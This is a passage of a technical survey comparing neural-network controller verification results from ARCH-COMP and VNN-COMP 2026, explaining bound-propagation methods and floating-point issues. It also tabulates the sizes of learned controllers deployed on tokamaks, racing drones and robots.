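CORA's proof took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach's proof, which used 1,024 pieces, took 3,466 seconds, about a hundred times as long. Hardware might explain part of the difference, because the organisers' description of the server lists no graphics processors for CROWN-Reach's network calculations.

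JuliaReach needed about ten seconds for its proof, which covers only a trillionth of the initial set. Covering the rest with boxes of the same size would take one machine more than 300,000 years. Choosing the pieces well could presumably shorten that time a great deal, but the estimate shows how far a proof for a small part of the set can be from a proof for the whole set.

Earlier tools did not always get this far. *POLAR* (2021) introduced the tool of that name and compared it with Verisig 2.0 on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid network. POLAR computed 50 steps in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours to compute the first three, and by the fourth its error bounds on the network's outputs had reached $10^{15}$. A faster computer would not have helped, because a method tends to fail within a few steps once its error bounds grow out of control.

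In a different quadrotor problem, the network chooses from a fixed list of commands, so the system switches abruptly between modes. The competition's quadrotor avoids this difficulty because its commands vary smoothly with the state. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reports a safety proof for the switching system in 13 seconds, compared with 961 seconds for Verisig 2.0.

### The cart and pole

The cart-and-pole benchmark looks much smaller. A cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright, and the state has only four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart starts within 10 cm of the middle of the track, and the pole starts within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of vertical.

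From the eighth second to the tenth, however, the cart must be within 1 mm of the middle. The pole must be within 0.001 radians of vertical, with an angular velocity within 0.001 radians per second of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it reaches the eighth second after 400 steps and completes the run after 500.

The organisers suspect that the number of steps is the problem, and a simple calculation supports them. If a tool's approximations made the computed set one per cent too wide at every step, and these errors multiplied, the set would be 22 per cent too wide after 20 steps, the horizon of the pendulum benchmarks. After 500 steps it would be about 145 times its correct width.

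The tight goal makes this worse. The computed position range has to shrink from 10 cm to 1 mm on either side of the middle in 400 steps, an average of about 1.1 per cent per step. A controller might shrink the range considerably faster in simulation and still leave little room for padding. A 1 cm goal would presumably be easier to verify over the same 400 steps, so I don't think the step count explains all of the difficulty.

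CORA's proof took 227 seconds and covers an initial set cut to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. The cart starts within 4 cm of the middle and the pole within 0.04 radians of vertical. Covering the original set would take three such pieces per dimension, or 81 runs, and about five hours at the same rate. This would work only if the pieces near the edge were no harder to verify than the one in the centre, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report trying it. CROWN-Reach stopped after six seconds without a verdict.

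### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another one in orbit. The plant is linear and has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The network is the largest in the competition. Once a second for 40 seconds it sets the thrust, and the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027.$$

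The left side is the speed in metres per second, and the square root on the right is the distance in metres. CORA and JuliaReach both failed to prove that the controller respects this limit, although their simulations looked fine.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved the same specification for a smaller initial set, with the full range of positions but half the range of each velocity (±0.14 instead of ±0.28 metres per second). CORA's developers also report that their computed set explodes over time, which would be a problem under any specification.

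The initial set may matter more. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, so the spacecraft can start as close as 99 metres to its target, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. Its highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, so some starting states are within about 7 millimetres per second of breaking the limit. If the spacecraft drifted straight towards its target from there without using its thrusters, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds. The controller therefore has to brake, and the tool has to show that it brakes in time with almost no room for padding.

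The highest starting speed in JuliaReach's smaller set is 0.198, which leaves a margin of about 20 centimetres per second. Splitting the full set into pieces of the same size wouldn't necessarily finish the proof, because JuliaReach proved the slowest quarter and the remaining pieces include the states with the least margin.

### How narrow are the initial sets?

Most of the controllers were verified only for a small region of starting states. The unicycle's two starting coordinates each vary by 0.05, its heading by 0.01 radians (just over half a degree) and its speed by 0.01. It travels about ten units to its goal. The navigating robot starts somewhere in a square with sides of 0.2, with its heading and speed known exactly. For the rotating rigid body, each of the six state variables starts within a range of 0.01.

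Narrow sets are less of a problem when only a few variables need covering. In the distance-keeping benchmark, each car's speed has a range of 0.2 metres per second. Covering every pair of speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second would take 10,000 runs, which JuliaReach could do in under an hour and a half at its present rate. Many of these pairs would be unsafe under any controller, but the runs would show which ones the tool can prove safe. For the rotating body, which has six variables, widening each range from 0.01 to 0.1 would take a million boxes of the present size.

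Better approximations can widen the initial sets that a tool can handle. Most of the competition's tools approximate the plant's equations with Taylor polynomials, and Verisig 2.0 treated sigmoid and tanh neurons the same way. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of the range and can become very inaccurate towards the ends. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use Chebyshev polynomials instead, which spread the error over the whole range. They compared how wide an initial set the Taylor and Chebyshev versions of the same method could handle. The competition's tools mostly bound neurons in other ways, so their gains might differ.

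For the cart with a rotating weight and sigmoid or tanh networks, the Chebyshev version handled sets 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide. If the larger figure applies in all four dimensions, the volume is nearly eight times as great. For a distance-keeping car with a tanh network, the gain was only five per cent. A ReLU controller gained nothing, since its neurons have a corner that neither kind of polynomial fits well. These proofs apply to a discrete-time version of the plant, so unlike the competition's proofs, they don't cover the time between steps. Xie and Alanwar argue that existing methods could add the missing bounds to both versions equally. That seems right for the comparison, but the bounds still have to be added.

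### Controllers that failed

Seven of the 23 problems ended in a counterexample. Finding one usually took less than a second and never more than seven seconds, because a tool needs only one bad run. These results are useful, though several reflect the benchmark's setup more than the controller.

The airplane has the widest initial set of the systems with 12 state variables that tools have verified or falsified. Three velocities and three angles each start anywhere between 0 and 1. The specification allows angles and sideways movement of at most 1, so some initial states already have angles at the limit. JuliaReach started all six variables at their highest values, and the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control steps, or 0.7 seconds. The model only loosely represents an airplane, since its mass, main moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1 and it has no separate aerodynamic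 forces.

Three tools falsified the double pendulum's "more robust" controller, while two verified its "less robust" one. The labels are confusing because the controllers face different specifications. Both start with all four state variables between 1.0 and 1.3, but the "more robust" controller must keep them at or below 1.5 and the other only at or below 2. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found the violation by starting with every variable at 1.3.

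The other five counterexamples come from the aircraft advisory benchmark. An aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below, and each second the networks advise the pilot how to climb or descend. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. CORA and CROWN-Reach simplified the pilot's choice to two rules: the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under the second rule, the system meets the separation requirement only for the slowest of four descent rates.

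Even that proof doesn't quite establish the original specification, because a pilot could mix choices and so receive different advisories later. The run starts 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet horizontally and ends 15 seconds before, so the violations in the counterexamples are losses of vertical separation while the aircraft are still apart horizontally, not collisions.

### immrax and the attitude-control result

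immrax models the command as varying continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system. This difference reversed the result for the single pendulum.

For the rotating rigid body, the table of immrax's results in the organisers' report marks the controller as falsified, but the text states that immrax verified it. The previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the same contradiction, but its closing discussion states that immrax found counterexamples for both this benchmark and the single pendulum. The 2026 discussion also names these two benchmarks as the clearest cases in which continuous feedback can change the outcome.

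This makes "falsified" the better-supported reading, but it isn't conclusive. Both reports describe and plot a particular pendulum run that breaks the specification, whereas for the rotating body they show only a computed set, with no such run. The benchmark's description may have added to the confusion, since it requires the system to avoid an unsafe region and then gives the aim as showing that this specification does not hold. A published counterexample would settle the question. In the version where the network holds each command for 0.1 seconds, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved in three to eight seconds that the body avoids the unsafe region.

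## Why does checking a network by itself scale so much further?

The largest controller with a complete proof in ARCH-COMP has about 20,800 parameters. Tools that check a network without a plant have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million, more than 6,000 times as many. Part of the difference arises because those properties cover very little, and the rest comes from how the control loop affects approximation errors.

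### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for open-loop verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost, most with a graphics processor (GPU). Benchmarks with 200 images typically allowed about 100 seconds per image.

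α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. CROWN-Reach uses the same bounding method for its controllers. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT came third with 2,679, or 79 per cent.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
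| Image generators for driving scenes | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 of 186 |
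| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

"Solved" includes counterexamples, but all 18 VGG16 results are proofs.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of their weights are zero and they take only two inputs. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but much harder to verify. One reason is that a transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU neurons. Another is that the benchmark excludes the images that a basic method could already verify.

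A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the competition can't establish whether those proofs are correct. The organisers overturn a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the people who designed the problems had already removed every image for which their own search found one.

### How bound propagation handles a large network

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label to an image $x_0$. The tool must show that no small change to the image changes the label. For each incorrect label, let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the incorrect one. This margin must stay positive for every image $x$ whose input values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

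The tool starts from the margin and works back through the layers. At each neuron it substitutes the straight line above or below the neuron's graph, whichever keeps the result a valid lower bound. When it reaches the input, it has

$$m(x) \;\ge\; w \cdot x + b$$

for some weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The worst possible change moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so the margin is at least

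$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If this number is positive, the rival can't win. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

When a ReLU neuron's input could be positive or negative, the tool can choose the slope of the line that bounds the neuron's output from below. α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, and can stop whenever the bound is good enough.

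When the best bound is still negative, the tool uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided neuron with input $z$ and splits the problem into two cases, $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$. The neuron is linear in each case. The tool then bounds both cases and splits again where necessary, until every case has a positive bound or one yields a counterexample. The cases are independent, so a GPU can bound many at once.

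Simple bound propagation can't make full use of a condition such as $z \ge 0$. Suppose the lower bound on the margin is $z$, which ranges from −1 to 1. When $z \ge 0$, the margin can't be negative, but a method that ignores the condition still returns −1. β-CROWN subtracts $\beta z$, with $\beta \ge 0$, before minimizing. Since $z$ isn't negative in this case, $z - \beta z$ is never greater than $z$, so it is still a valid lower bound. With $\beta = 1$ it equals zero everywhere, and the result improves from −1 to 0. β-CROWN adjusts the $\beta$ values by gradient methods too.

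The number of cases depends mainly on how many neurons are undecided, which can be a small fraction of the total. ReluSplitter, a program used for one of the benchmarks, makes problems harder by rewriting a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in that benchmark, while PyRAT solved 94.

### Small changes around one image

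Few neurons are undecided when the input set is very small. If the pixels can hardly change, most neurons' inputs stay on one side of zero, and the network is almost linear over the whole set.

The transformer problems let each colour value change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as a 4,000th of a degree. The VGG16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing the whole image, but Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes.

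Proving safety against larger changes is much harder, even for networks trained specifically for such proofs. One CIFAR-10 classifier labels 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent are both correctly labelled and safe against changes of two colour steps. The same architecture, trained separately for changes of eight steps, labelled 57.2 per cent of the images correctly, and 35.5 per cent had a proof.

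Each of these proofs holds only for inputs close to one image. Some VNN-COMP problems cover wide ranges, but mostly for networks with few inputs. The lattice problems cover a whole square of inputs, from −2 to 2 in each dimension. Two other benchmarks check stability or safety certificates for controllers over whole regions of states, but their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

### Fifty copies of one network

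Unrolling turns a closed-loop problem into an open-loop one by chaining together one copy of the network and the plant for each control step. The quadrotor controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Over 50 steps, the chain contains 9,600 neurons in 150 hidden layers, with a copy of the plant's equations after every third layer.

This chain isn't large by VNN-COMP standards. Even with each copy's parameters counted separately, it has about 467,000, roughly 1/300 as many as VGG16. But it is very deep, whereas the larger CIFAR-100 classifier has 21 layers.

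Depth matters because errors carry over from one step to the next. If the computed set is too wide at step 10, the neurons at step 11 receive wider input ranges, so more of them are undecided and the bands around their graphs are higher. This makes the set at step 11 wider still, even without counting any loss of correlation between state and command.

An image classifier only needs the correct label's score to stay above the others, so a loose bound is good enough if the margin is large. But the unicycle controller has to bring the heading within 0.06 radians of zero and the sideways position within 0.2 units of its target, after up to 50 steps of accumulated error.

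The plant is often the main source of that error. Network verifiers have ready-made bounds for a library of basic functions, sometimes including sines and cosines, but not for combinations such as the unicycle's $v\cos\theta$. They therefore bound the cosine and the product separately and then combine the results. Akinwande and colleagues tested this on the unicycle. After 15 steps, the computed set was about 3.3 times smaller by volume than with their own faster method, but the calculation took 88 seconds instead of 12.

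Network verifiers can handle nonlinear equations. One VNN-COMP benchmark builds the sines, cosines and squares of a power grid's equations into the network, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 problems. But each of those networks contains the equations only once. A plant that moves continuously adds another difficulty, because the solution of a differential equation usually can't be written as a finite chain of basic functions. Verifying such a plant requires either replacing the solution with a formula for discrete steps or using a different kind of tool.

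Cai, Fan and Bak tried unrolling on an emergency braking system whose network includes an image generator in place of the camera. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and checked the unrolled chain with α,β-CROWN. They could unroll at most three steps, and 3,868 cells were still undecided after 374 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues later settled 1,116 of these, apparently most of them with a simple bound on braking distance that requires no analysis of the network.

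### NP-complete and undecidable problems

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which Szász and colleagues attribute to a 2017 paper by Katz and co-workers. A counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But no known method always finds a counterexample, or proves that none exists, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

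A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU illustrates why. It turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "$p$ is true, or $q$ is false, or $r$ is true", and the task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. To build such a network, let each input lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause becomes the neuron

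$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - p - (1 - q) - r\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons for each variable compute

$$\text{ReLU}(p) - \text{ReLU}(2p - 1),$$

which is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and thousands of scheduling and planning problems reduce to puzzles of this kind.

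This describes the hardest cases. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles, each of which had up to 100 variables.

Nonlinear plants and hybrid systems, which switch between modes, can be worse in principle because reachability is undecidable for many types of system. Roughly speaking, the motion of some of these systems can carry out the steps of any computer program. A method that always determined whether such a system reaches a given state would therefore also determine whether any program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

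That argument needs an unlimited number of steps. If the horizon is fixed, the controller is a ReLU network, and the plant is discrete-time and piecewise linear, then the unrolled loop is a larger ReLU network, and verifying it is again NP-complete. The complexity results therefore explain little of the gap in scale. Verifying VGG16 is in the same worst-case class as verifying a small controller, and undecidability doesn't prevent a tool from proving many individual systems safe if it can return "unknown" for others.

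### Putting the plant inside the network verifier

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is an attempt to bring the methods of VNN-COMP to the control loop. Like OvertPoly, it replaces the differential equation with discrete steps,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta\,\big(F(x_t) + B\,\pi(x_t) + \epsilon_t\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the length of a step, $F$ is the plant's own motion, $B$ determines how the command acts on the state, and $\epsilon_t$ is a disturbance. This is called Euler's method.

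To bound one component $f$ of $F$, CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's lower surface of flat pieces, whose height at each grid point $p$ is $L(p)$. It then takes a plane with any slope $a$ and moves it down until it lies below all the grid values:

$$f(x) \;\ge\; a \cdot x + \min_p \big(L(p) - a \cdot p\big).$$

An upper plane works the same way. Every slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes with gradient methods, as α-CROWN does for neurons. Because the planes have the same form as the lines that bound a neuron, the verifier can treat the plant's functions as extra nodes in the network and propagate bounds through the whole loop.

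CLIPPER begins with concrete reachability, enclosing the states in a box after every step, and uses symbolic reachability only for steps where the check fails. If this isn't enough, it splits the initial set, the states at an intermediate step, or a neuron, using gradients to estimate which split will help most.

In a test with 96 pieces on two benchmarks, allowing cuts at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume than cutting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer. CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split on any benchmark. Only seven of the unicycle network's 500 neurons were undecided during the first pass, so splitting the state helped more. The networks in ARCH-COMP are small enough that the plant causes most of the error.

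Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problems from ARCH-COMP's 2025 suite. It proved the specification for six of them. For the other four, the specification fails in the discrete-time model, and "solved" means that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. By the same standard, CORA solved eight problems and immrax solved seven. On the distance-keeping car, CLIPPER took half a second and CORA took 60 seconds. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit badly when a set rotates. No tool solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems.

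These results are not comparable with the competition's. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the quadrotor safe in continuous time but failed on the discrete-time version. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to alter its code. They also ran everything on an ordinary workstation with 64 GB of memory.

Changing the model can change whether a controller meets its specification. The single pendulum and the two small controllers for the cart with a rotating weight satisfy their specifications in continuous time but fail them in this discrete-time version. Euler's method probably causes the cart's failures. The cart swings back and forth on a spring, and with half-second steps the method makes this swing grow by about 12 per cent per step, or threefold over the ten steps, whereas the real swing wouldn't grow.

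For the cart's large controller, Akinwande and colleagues list a time step of one second and require the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2. With that step, the formula puts the cart below −2.3 after three steps from every starting state, whatever the network commands. Yet five tools certified this controller, so the published description doesn't match the result. The experiments presumably used a shorter step.

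### Exact arithmetic and the network that runs

The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0, because the computer rounds $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1 in both.

Verifiers round numbers too, and careless rounding can make their proofs wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented techniques that efficiently found such failures in two verifiers. Carefully designed verifiers avoid them by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Their bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues found that they don't always hold for the deployed network. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network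 would still round. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order between runs, so a network can give different outputs for the same input.

In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the specification with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network with a fixed version of standard software. If its output missed by less than 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the counterexample couldn't be used against another tool's proof.

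PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only for calculations on CPUs. PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but it used a GPU in 2026.

Programming errors in the verifiers may be a bigger risk than rounding. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

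For a small controller, engineers could treat rounding as a disturbance. When a neuron adds 65 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about four millionths of the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. Engineers can bound the resulting error in the command and include it in the plant model alongside wind or sensor noise, so that the proof covers every order of operations. They could also use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit and makes rounding errors easier to bound.

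## How large are the learned controllers that run on real hardware?

Many learned controllers that have run on real machines are no larger than the networks in ARCH-COMP. One that held a fusion plasma in place for two thirds of a second has 64 neurons, fewer than the distance-keeping car's network. These controllers mostly go beyond the benchmarks in other ways, such as how many sensors they read and how many control steps they run for. But robots that work from camera images use networks with millions or billions of parameters.

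### Controlling a plasma with magnets

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma away from the walls. Its control system reads magnetic sensors and adjusts the currents in a set of coils, and it must act quickly because some instabilities grow within milliseconds. The first learned policy to do this ran on the TCV tokamak in 2022, and groups at several other tokamaks have since trained their own.

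Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced the shape controller of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, with a neural network that reads raw magnetic measurements and coil currents and sends commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds. They give the network's size as 132 × 256 × 18, with ReLU neurons. The 18 matches the number of coils. If 132 is the number of inputs, the network has one hidden layer of 256 neurons and about 38,700 parameters.

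The paper doesn't state that 132 is the input width, but it probably is. A second network, used only to score the first during training, is described as 552 × 256 × 1, where the last number is clearly the single output. If 132 were instead a hidden layer, the count would be roughly 54,000, so the doubt doesn't matter much. The input width may also have varied, since the four controllers used between 69 and 94 magnetic sensors each.

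In the longest reported run, the network controlled the plasma for three seconds, or 12,000 steps. During training it had acted only once per millisecond, for at most 1,000 steps at a time. A conventional controller running at 20,000 steps per second helped to hold the plasma's vertical position for part of the run, and control was no worse after the operators switched it off. The plasma's centre stayed on target throughout, but its outer edge moved well towards the wall. Controllers from a second round of training kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target.

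### Two controllers on one machine

Two learned controllers have run on the plasma of EXL-50U, a more compact tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, used a network with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons each. Its three inputs are the errors in the plasma's current, radial position and vertical position, and its six outputs are coil voltages. It has 1,382 parameters, fewer than the distance-keeping car's network. The policy ran at 1,000 steps per second for up to 650 milliseconds. Compared with EXL-50U's usual controller in a similar discharge, it reduced the average radial error from 16 mm to 5 mm and held the current about equally well.

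Guo and colleagues found their network too slow to control the fast coils that stop the plasma from drifting up or down, so they kept the usual PID controller for those coils. A PID controller computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a network more than 140 times larger to control the same loop. It has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 198,000 parameters. It takes the plasma's vertical displacement as input and outputs one voltage. The network took over control in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, it held the plasma about as accurately as the PID controller had just before, with an average error usually between 1 and 5 mm, and it used less voltage in all seven.

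The longest run shown lasted 200 milliseconds. That would be 2,000 steps at the simulation's rate of 10,000 per second, but Xing and colleagues do not give the rate on the machine. They also do not name the type of neuron. They built a variant that uses the accumulated past error, but do not make clear whether it ran on the plasma.

The size of this network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because it has only one input and one output. Training covered displacements of up to 5 cm either way. A verifier could cut that range into 10,000 pieces and bound the voltage on each one very tightly, however many neurons the network has. The difficulty is in the plant, whose full circuit model has 386 state variables for one moment of one discharge. In simulation, Xing and colleagues replaced that model every 10 milliseconds because the plasma kept changing. On the machine, control became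 visibly worse once the plasma current started to fall.

### Policies that sit above conventional controllers

Some fusion policies leave control of the coils to older software or depend on other networks for their measurements. The policy in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) set 17 coil voltages directly on the Chinese tokamak HL-3, 1,000 times a second for 400 milliseconds. It received the plasma current, six numbers for the plasma's shape and position, and targets for all seven. A separate neural network estimated the shape from magnetic measurements, so a proof about the whole loop would have to cover both networks.

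Slower policies have run on DIII-D. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) controlled how fast the plasma rotates at different depths. Their policy takes 20 inputs and sets four quantities, including the power of the heating beams, every 20 milliseconds. It ran for at least 3.7 seconds, or about 185 steps. They list every layer of the network that simulated the plasma during training, but not the layers of the policy. On DIII-D, the rotation followed its targets with a steady offset.

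Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to keep the plasma pressure high without triggering an instability that often ends a discharge. The policy takes 165 inputs, from five profiles of the plasma with 33 points each, and has two outputs, the total beam power and one measure of the plasma's shape. Conventional controllers turn these outputs into commands for eight beams and the magnetic coils. The paper's text does not give the network's layer widths.

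In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) used a network on the TCV tokamak to choose target currents for the coils. Conventional control loops running at 10,000 steps per second then drove the coils towards those targets. The network was trained to imitate a physics program rather than by trial and error. They tried two to four layers of 128 or 256 neurons, placed after a block that encodes the desired plasma shape, but do not report which version ran on TCV. The layers alone would have very roughly 20,000 to 210,000 parameters.

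Conventional software underneath a network can protect the machine, but it can also cause failures that a model of only the network and plasma would miss. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the system began a deliberate early shutdown by quickly lowering the plasma current. The machine's protection system wrongly classified this as an emergency and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. Seo and colleagues lost a discharge in a similar way. Their most cautious policy called for less beam power to avoid an instability, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set and the training had left out. A proof would need a plant model that includes both the protection system and this minimum.

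### Drones and walking robots

Small networks also fly drones. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 21,100 parameters, almost the same number as the largest controller with a complete proof in ARCH-COMP. The policy's 31 inputs are an estimate of the drone's own state, the position of the next gate and the previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates 100 times a second, and a conventional flight controller sets the motors. A race lasts about 17 seconds, or 1,700 steps.

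A separate network finds the gates in the camera image, and a filter combines its results with motion measurements, so the policy never receives an image. This keeps the policy small but moves much of the problem into the perception system, where errors depend on lighting and motion blur.

Walking robots need more memory, because they can't directly measure how slippery the ground is or how much weight they carry. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses two networks on a four-legged robot. Ten times a second, the first summarises the conditions over the last 50 time steps in eight numbers. The second takes those eight numbers, 30 measurements and the 12 previous commands, and sets 12 joint angles 100 times a second. It has three layers with a hidden width of 128, which gives about 25,000 parameters if the three layers include the output layer and about 41,000 if they don't.

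Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2024) controlled a humanoid robot with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in *Real-world humanoid locomotion with reinforcement learning*. The transformer has 1.4 million parameters, takes the last 16 control steps as input and runs 50 times a second, or 180,000 times in an hour of walking.

### Robots that see and follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has 2.2 billion parameters. Most are in the part that interprets the images and instruction about ten times a second. A smaller part generates movements in batches of 16, which the robot carries out at 120 per second.

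The robot company Figure divides the work similarly. Its *Helix* (2025) uses a model with 7 billion parameters to interpret the scene seven to nine times a second, and a model with 80 million parameters to set 35 joints of a humanoid's upper body 200 times a second. *Helix 02* (2026) adds a third network with 10 million parameters, which keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. This network replaced a large body of handwritten control code.

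No closed-loop tool can verify controllers close to these sizes. A proof would also need an equation for the image the camera would record in every possible state of the room.

### The controllers side by side

The table includes the controllers whose parameter count is known exactly or within a narrow range. Counts up to 198,000 follow from the layer sizes, and the developers report the larger ones. "Memory" means the network receives or stores information from earlier steps other than its own last command.

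| Controller | Hidden layers | Parameters | Inputs | Outputs | Steps per second | Control steps | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXL-50U current and position (Guo and colleagues) | 2 × 32 | 1,382 | 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 650 | none |
| Racing drone (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 2 × 128 | 21,124 | 31 | 4 | 100 | about 1,700 | none |
| Four-legged robot, joint policy (Kumar and colleagues) | 2 or 3 × 128 | 25,000 or 41,000 | 50 | 12 | 100 | 6,000 per minute | last 50 steps, through a second network |
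| DIII-D shape (Subbotin and colleagues) | 1 × 256 | 38,674 | 132 | 18 | 4,000 | 12,000 | none |
| EXL-50U vertical position (Xing and colleagues) | 4 × 256 | 198,145 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 in simulation | 2,000 at that rate | none, or the accumulated error |
| Humanoid walking (Radosavovic and colleagues) | transformer | 1.4 million | body and joint measurements | joint commands | 50 | 3,000 per minute | last 16 steps |
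| *Helix 02*, balance network | not stated | 10 million | body and joint measurements | joint commands | 1,000 | 60,000 per minute | not stated |
| *GR00T N1* | transformer | 2.2 billion | images, text, joint positions | batches of 16 movements | 120 | 7,200 per minute | none |
| *Helix*, both networks | transformers | 7.08 billion | images, text, joint positions | 35 | 200 | 12,000 per minute | not stated |

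The first four controllers are well below the competition's ceiling of a thousand neurons, although the four-legged robot's count leaves out its second network. The vertical-position controller, with 1,024 neurons, is barely above that. By neuron count alone, verification tools would seem able to handle many of the controllers that already run on real hardware.

The DIII-D network has only about twice as many parameters as the largest controller with a complete proof. But it has 11 times as many inputs and six times as many outputs as the quadrotor controller, and its run has 240 times as many steps.

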